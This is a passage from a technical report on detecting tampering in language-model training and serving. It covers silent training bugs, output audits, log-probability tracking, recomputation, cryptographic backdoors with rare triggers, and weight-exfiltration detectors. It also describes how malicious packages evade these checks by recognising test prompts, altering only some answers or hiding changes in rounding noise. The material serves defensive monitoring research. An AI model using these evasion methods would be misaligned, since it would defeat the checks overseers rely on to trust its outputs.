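- **26 March:** An update was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- **16 April:** A new instruction told the model to write less. Anthropic removed it on 20 April, after a broader test showed a 3% drop in performance.

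The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff and customers were using different builds.

Stella Laurenzo, who is outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and reported that Claude had begun editing code sooner and with less research. According to InfoQ, the symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's account, though the account did not confirm all her claims. The instruction to give shorter answers also matters for security, because it had passed several weeks of internal testing and a malicious package could add a sentence with a similar effect.

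Other companies have published less. In May 2026, OpenAI fixed two problems that it said could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it did not say what they were, according to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes user reports of garbled and repeated text from GLM-5 in complex coding tasks, which Zhipu linked to heavy load.

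### Silent errors in training

Faults during training can do more lasting harm, because they change the weights. In 2022, Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 graphics processors. Some layers were small enough for every processor to keep a full copy, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. Because of a bug in DeepSpeed, a library for large-scale training, only one processor's copy had a limit on the size of its weight updates. The copies slowly diverged, but the usual measures of progress looked normal and nobody noticed for ten days.

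*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 88 silent training errors, which damage a model or waste computing time without stopping the program. The trainers' own code caused 32% of them. The framework caused another 32%, mathematical operations 12% and the compiler 8%, so about half came from software that most companies get from outsiders. Hardware caused 12%. In one case, a missing check in PyTorch's compiler could make the model stop learning while the training program kept running.

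Their tool, TrainCheck, looks for broken rules inside the training process. It works as follows:

1. It records function calls and changes to variables in training programs that are known to work.
2. It proposes rules that fit these records, such as "these copies of a layer have the same weights".
3. It works out when each rule applies. The rule about copies does not apply to layers that engineers have deliberately split between processors.
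4. It checks the rules continuously during a new training run.

The third step does the most to prevent false alarms. Without it, TrainCheck would raise an alarm about every split layer. Checking precise rules also avoids the false alarms that come from monitoring loss, the usual measure of a model's error, because loss rises and falls even in healthy training. TrainCheck could still flag a legitimate new method if it learned a rule from too narrow a range of programs.

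Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 known errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step. Existing methods caught only two, according to the researchers' university (University of Michigan, 2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

The 20 errors were accidental, so the results do not show how well TrainCheck would detect deliberate sabotage. Like ModelShield, it relies on replacing functions, and a malicious package could restore the originals. If a library was already malicious when TrainCheck learned its rules, those rules could also treat the malicious behaviour as normal.

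Even rounding differences can ruin training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own answers. One program often generates the answers and another recalculates their probabilities before updating the weights. Xin and colleagues compared ordinary software, in which the two programs calculated slightly different probabilities, with a version in which the probabilities matched exactly. With the ordinary software, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps. With the matching version, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843. An engineer who saw only the drop in reward might reasonably suspect a serious bug or sabotage.

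### Cover for an attacker

Suppose a malicious package changed ten of Qwen's answers to the 1,319 maths problems. Load alone changed 33 answers, so ten more would not stand out. A defender who investigated every change in wording would have 790 false alarms to read. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed with load, so comparing it with a matching reference run would reveal all ten. The comparison would still miss a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the test.

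Engineers often give tests some tolerance so that harmless differences don't cause failures. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the habit of widening that tolerance whenever a test fails. A wider tolerance lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected by the test, and the compiler-activated backdoor that Chen and colleagues built starts from differences of about a millionth. Lower precision makes the problem worse. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding errors in distributed training, was built partly because rounding errors in low-precision formats are hard to tell from bugs.

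Accidental faults also give a saboteur an innocent explanation. Anthropic's compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token, and a package that forced less probable tokens, as the attack by You and colleagues can, might cause similar complaints. An engineer would suspect a bug first and usually be right. A better test is to reproduce the fault with a small program and show that a specific fix removes it. Anthropic reproduced the compiler bug this way but could not do so on Sonnet 4, where it rolled back the change as a precaution.

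ByteDance has faced both alleged sabotage by an intern and faulty graphics processors that silently corrupted the training of language models. According to *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), these faults often develop as processors age and may appear only with particular data, so a defective processor can pass a standard stress test. ByteDance's diagnostic tool, which replays the exact workload and data that caused the failure, has handled 40 such incidents. Replaying the same job on healthy processors can help distinguish sabotage from faulty hardware. If the job fails there too, the cause is probably in the software or the data.

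## Can tampering be detected from a model's outputs?

Tests of a model's outputs can detect tampering that changes many answers, and in some cases these tests cost less than a dollar a year. They will almost never find a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. Rerunning real requests on clean software can expose such a backdoor when somebody uses it, but may miss changes no larger than rounding differences.

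Researchers developed most of these tests to catch companies that quietly replace a model with a cheaper one. The tests also apply to compromised libraries, because they check for changes in behaviour, whatever the cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

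| Method | What the tester compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | New answers with stored ones | Ordinary use of the service |
| Two-sample test | Many answers from the service with many from a reference run | Ordinary use, plus the reference answers |
| Probability tracking | The probabilities of possible next tokens, over time | A service that reports these probabilities |
| Recomputation | Each returned token with the one that clean software would choose | The weights, the sampling code and the random seed |

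### Fixed prompts with stored answers

A company can store a model's answers to a set of prompts while it believes the software is clean, then send the same prompts again after every update. If the serving engine runs in deterministic mode, even one changed answer is worth investigating. Without that mode, rounding differences alone change the wording of many answers, so the company has to compare more stable measures, such as the share of correct answers or refusals.

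Small changes in such a share take many prompts to detect. Suppose a malicious package makes a model refuse 3% of requests instead of 2%. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)²

n = 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the power). The middle bracket measures how much the counts vary by chance. With 3,800 prompts per version, the company would expect about 76 refusals from the clean version and 114 from the altered one. Detecting a rise to only 2.5% would take about 13,800 prompts per version. A company that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

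The cost of testing a model's outputs depends on the number of prompts and the length of the answers. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, a public project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company that depends on a model could easily afford that.

Fixed prompts work best when the tester knows which behaviour matters. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, checked how other companies' copies of the model used tools. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some copies scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to a reference version.

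### The two-sample test

A tester who doesn't know which behaviour might have changed can compare the answers as a whole. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works as follows:

1. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from a reference run, using the same settings for both.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is their similarity.
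3. The tester averages the similarities and calculates: difference = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups.
4. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and repeats the calculation. If the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

Suppose two answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average, while two answers from different sources share 9. The difference is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be near zero. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

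With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also detected additional training on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Changing a model's weights tends to affect its answers on every subject, so the tester did not have to guess which subject to test. A package that leaves the weights unchanged can alter answers much more selectively.

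In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses for accessing a model) at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights. At the test's 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Some endpoints' answers differed as much as a different model's would. Each audit cost less than $1. The test does not reveal causes, and quantization or unusual settings are much more likely explanations than sabotage.

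The test did worse in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach 5% by chance. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model hosted by reputable companies, because the companies used different serving software. A tester who gets a positive result therefore needs to rule out different software before suspecting tampering.

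### Newer tests that need only the answers

Several newer methods are designed to get more information from each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically compares it with 100 from a reference model. If the models are the same, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the reference model's answers when these are ordered by likelihood. Karvonen and colleagues note that this test could not reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

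*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a test on 16 commercial endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) looked at 17 services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they send requests, and tested 24 endpoints directly. It counts a model's fingerprint as evidence of substitution only if the fingerprint matches another specific model. This sensibly guards against false accusations, but it would miss a compromised package that leaves the right model in place, as they usually do.

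The most promising of these methods for detecting small changes uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the first word of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call them border inputs. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by g, and the temperature is T, the software chooses between them with this probability:

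probability of the first token = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If tampering raises g to 0.01, the probability becomes 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and detecting the change would take a very large number of answers. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability becomes 99.995%, so a handful of answers is enough.

To find border inputs, the tester sends each of a set of random prompts three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and put its cost at about a thirtieth of the next best output-only method's. The test is sensitive enough to react to harmless changes too, such as a new graphics processor. A company can use it to decide when to investigate, but needs other evidence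 to establish why the answers changed.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some services report the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, which contain more information than the token itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities. They repeat this, average the values for each token and calculate:

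S = average over all tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

Averaging reduces the effect of rounding. As in the two-sample test, shuffling the measurements shows how large S would normally be by chance.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small models. Some changes were as small as one extra training step. In the table, guessing would score 0.5.

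| Method | Detection score (ROC-AUC) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Two-sample test | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so log-probability tracking may be no more accurate than the algebra questions, but it clearly costs less.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They could not confirm any of them, so the false-alarm rate on real services is unknown. Two of the companies they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. In one case the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Editing a tokenizer's vocabulary to swap one word for another would look similar if the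 test happened to produce that word.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities. A company that runs its own model can record them, but a malicious package in the same process could falsify the record. The method also misses the attack by You and colleagues, which forces particular tokens after the model has correctly calculated the probabilities.

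### Why test prompts rarely find a trigger

All these methods detect a change only if it affects the test prompts. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt per million. The chance that at least one of 10,000 random test prompts contains it is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

A 95% chance of hitting the trigger would take about 3 million prompts, and the tester would still have to recognise the altered answer. Attackers can also choose much rarer triggers, such as an exact combination of pixel values. Probability tracking does not help find the trigger, because it sends the same prompt, the letter "x", every hour.

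### Could a cleverer search find it?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can make it infeasible for a tester to find the trigger from the model's answers, even if the tester chooses each new prompt based on earlier answers. Their first result assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to perform but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

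The proof uses a digital signature as the trigger. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and finding such an input is infeasible without the attacker's secret key, even for a tester who can query both models side by side.

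The proof covers only "efficient" testers, whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible signature. It also does not rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting the altered model, where Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone may notice the signature check.

In a second result, the backdoor is also hidden from inspection, but the proof covers a much narrower class of models. It applies to small networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, and does not extend to large language models. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient tester can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all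 the weights and training data.

Despite both results, a clean copy of the model can still help a company detect tampering. In the first result, the tester can compare the two models but cannot find an input on which their answers differ. But the attacker must send such an input to use the backdoor, and if the company also runs that input through the clean copy, it will get a different answer. In the second result, the tester must decide whether a model was honestly trained without having an untampered version of it. A company that has the hash of the clean file can detect any change to that file immediately.

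Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only mislabel training examples cannot hide a backdoor this well. A defender can work out the trigger rule by repeating the training, given the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. Those examples may be difficult to obtain, and the result does not cover backdoors in external code. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, for example, code around an untouched model altered its output only when a check based on a secret key succeeded.

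A defender may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to do this by querying the model and combining its outputs. These methods work only if the correct answers to the task follow certain mathematical patterns.

### Recomputing real requests

Recomputation checks requests that customers, and possibly attackers, have actually sent. Karvonen and colleagues use the random seed to make the comparison precise:

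1. The service and the reference run use the same seed for a request, so both should draw the same random numbers.
2. The service answers normally, and the company stores the request and the answer.
3. The reference run reads both and works out which token it would have chosen at each position.
4. If the tokens differ, the tester calculates: gap = reference's score for its own token − reference's score for the returned token. Both scores include the random numbers.

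Suppose the reference run scores "deny" at 9.20 and "allow" at 4.10, but the service returned "allow". The gap of 5.10 is far too large to come from ordinary rounding. If "allow" had scored 9.19, rounding could explain the different output.

More than 98% of tokens matched when the service was working correctly. For models with about 8 billion weights, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization or a wrong seed with high accuracy, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate results at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method still detected a quantized model when its temperature had been adjusted to disguise it, while a simpler test based on average probabilities did little better than guessing.

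The seed also helps detect the attack by You and colleagues. It can be used to check which token the agreed random number would have produced, so even a single forced token can stand out. This works only if the seed comes from a trusted source and the reference run uses clean sampling code.

Recomputing a model's outputs requires its weights, so customers cannot do this for closed models. For open models, customers can request answers at temperature zero, which requires no shared seed, and check them on their own machines. A company that serves its own model can check all its traffic.

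How likely is it to catch a trigger? If the company recomputes a random 1% of requests and the attacker uses the trigger k times, the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^k:

| Times the attacker uses the trigger | Chance that the company checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

These figures hold even if the attacker's trigger is as rare as one prompt in a trillion, because the attacker supplies it. Recomputing 1% of the traffic would add only about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing work, because a model can typically read a finished answer three to five times as fast as it writes one.

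The company also has to examine each answer separately. Karvonen and colleagues mostly average the gaps over many tokens and limit the influence of extreme values, which suits a fault that affects every request, but a single altered answer could go unnoticed in such an average. They recommend running several detectors together, including some that give more weight to rare, large gaps.

### What must the reference run not share?

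If the service and the reference run load the same malicious package, both will produce the altered answer and the comparison will show no difference. The reference run therefore needs a copy of the software from before the attack, or different software that does the same job. For the compiler-activated backdoor that Chen and colleagues built, the reference run should use the original, uncompiled model.

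Using different software for the reference run makes the comparison less precise. Karvonen and colleagues found that running one model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced output differences about as large as those caused by lower-precision storage. A tester who accepts differences of that size will also miss tampering with effects of that size. A practical compromise is to keep the same hardware and serving engine but replace the other packages with older versions or alternatives. A second reference run on a different engine could then check for large changes caused by the original engine.

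The stored requests must also match what customers sent. If a compromised tokenizer adds a hidden instruction to a message before the company stores it, the reference run will receive the same instruction and reproduce the altered answer. The company should therefore record each request before any suspect package handles it. It should also record the answer as the customer receives it, because comparing only token numbers would miss a tokenizer that turns the number for "deny" into the word "allow". A separate process at the edge of the service can record both.

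Recomputation also fails to detect a backdoor in the weights, such as the one left by the main attack in *(A)iSpy*, because clean software running the same weights will reproduce the backdoor's behaviour.

### How much can an attacker hide in the rounding?

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) compared untampered copies of four models with trusted reference runs. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but an answer contains many tokens, so 41% to 87% of answers had at least one mismatch. Investigating every mismatch would therefore mean investigating a large part of the traffic.

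Their method takes account of the size of the gap and collects evidence across many answers. In simplified form, it resembles a gambler's fund that starts at 1. Suppose at most 5% of clean answers contain a mismatch with a large gap. Each such answer might multiply the fund by 4.8, while every other answer multiplies it by 0.8. On clean traffic, the average multiplier is then at most:

0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1

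Four suspicious answers in a row would raise the fund from 1 to about 531. But if the fund has no tendency to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the company watches. The researchers raise an alarm at 200 and allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the clean rate. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, whereas the weekly refusal test had a 5% chance of one every week. This limit holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same.

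Tests of the method used two versions of an attacker who leaks secrets by choosing among plausible tokens. One did not know the random seed, while the other knew it and changed tokens only where two were nearly tied.

| Model | Clean answers with a mismatch | Attacker without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Attacker with the seed, leaking at the fastest rate tested: caught within 250 answers |
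|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams of clean traffic per model, though they built these streams by resampling a much smaller set of answers. An earlier rule from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) raised an alarm on at least 98% of the clean streams. That comparison is rather harsh, because the earlier rule grades individual tokens without specifying how many bad ones should cause an alarm, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the number at one.

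The attacker who knows the seed is the more realistic threat, because a malicious package can normally read the seed if it runs in the same process as the sampling code. Changing only near-ties greatly limits the package's control over the output. It could change which of two products the model picks when the model is almost undecided, but it cannot turn a confident "deny" into "allow".

### Fingerprints and mathematical proofs

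Other methods check values the model computes internally. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compact record of the largest values in the model's last layer. A checker recomputes these values and accepts the answer if the differences stay below set limits. Karvonen and colleagues found these limits too loose to detect small changes such as quantization. Their fingerprint, a compressed record of the values in a layer, detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than existing methods.

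Fingerprints do not show how the software chose its tokens, so a malicious package could write any text, run it through the correct model and record a valid fingerprint. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also reports that *TOPLOC* misses some changes in earlier layers and in the prompt if the final values stay almost the same.

Cryptographic proofs could give stronger assurance. The service produces a proof that it performed an agreed calculation, and a checker can verify the proof without repeating all the work. The proof in *Sable* (2026) covers the weights, the random seed and the choice of tokens, so it would expose software that broke the agreed sampling rule. Such proofs have been very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an older system that needed about 30 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token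 answer would take about six weeks.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. In a test on a model with 70 billion weights, a single false part had a 1.86% chance of being checked, so a one-off attack would almost certainly escape. If the same fault occurred every time, about 160 independent audits would give a 95% chance of catching it.

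### Software that recognises a test

A malicious package can read each request, so it can behave well whenever it recognises a test. A test that sends the single letter "x" every hour from the same account, for example, is easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that a dishonest provider could send unusual test prompts to the correct model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. Karvonen and colleagues note that temperature-zero checks have the same weakness, since software could run correctly at that setting and misbehave at others.

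An attacker can also make tampering harder to detect by altering only some answers. The two-sample test is especially vulnerable to this because the difference it measures is proportional to the square of the share of answers altered. If a package alters one answer in ten at random, the expected difference is 0.1², or 1%, of what it would be if every answer were altered, so the tester would need far more answers to detect it.

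Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic, come from ordinary accounts and change regularly. Recomputation works better because the company can choose which requests to check after the answers have gone out, so the package has no test to recognise. *Seal, Then Sample* applies the same principle by making the service commit to its whole calculation before a random number determines which parts it must prove.

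If a company recomputes a random 1% of its traffic, an attacker who needs to tamper with only one response still has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The company can reduce this risk by recomputing every request that could do serious harm, such as one that approves a large payment or deletes files, and holding the action until the output matches the reference run.
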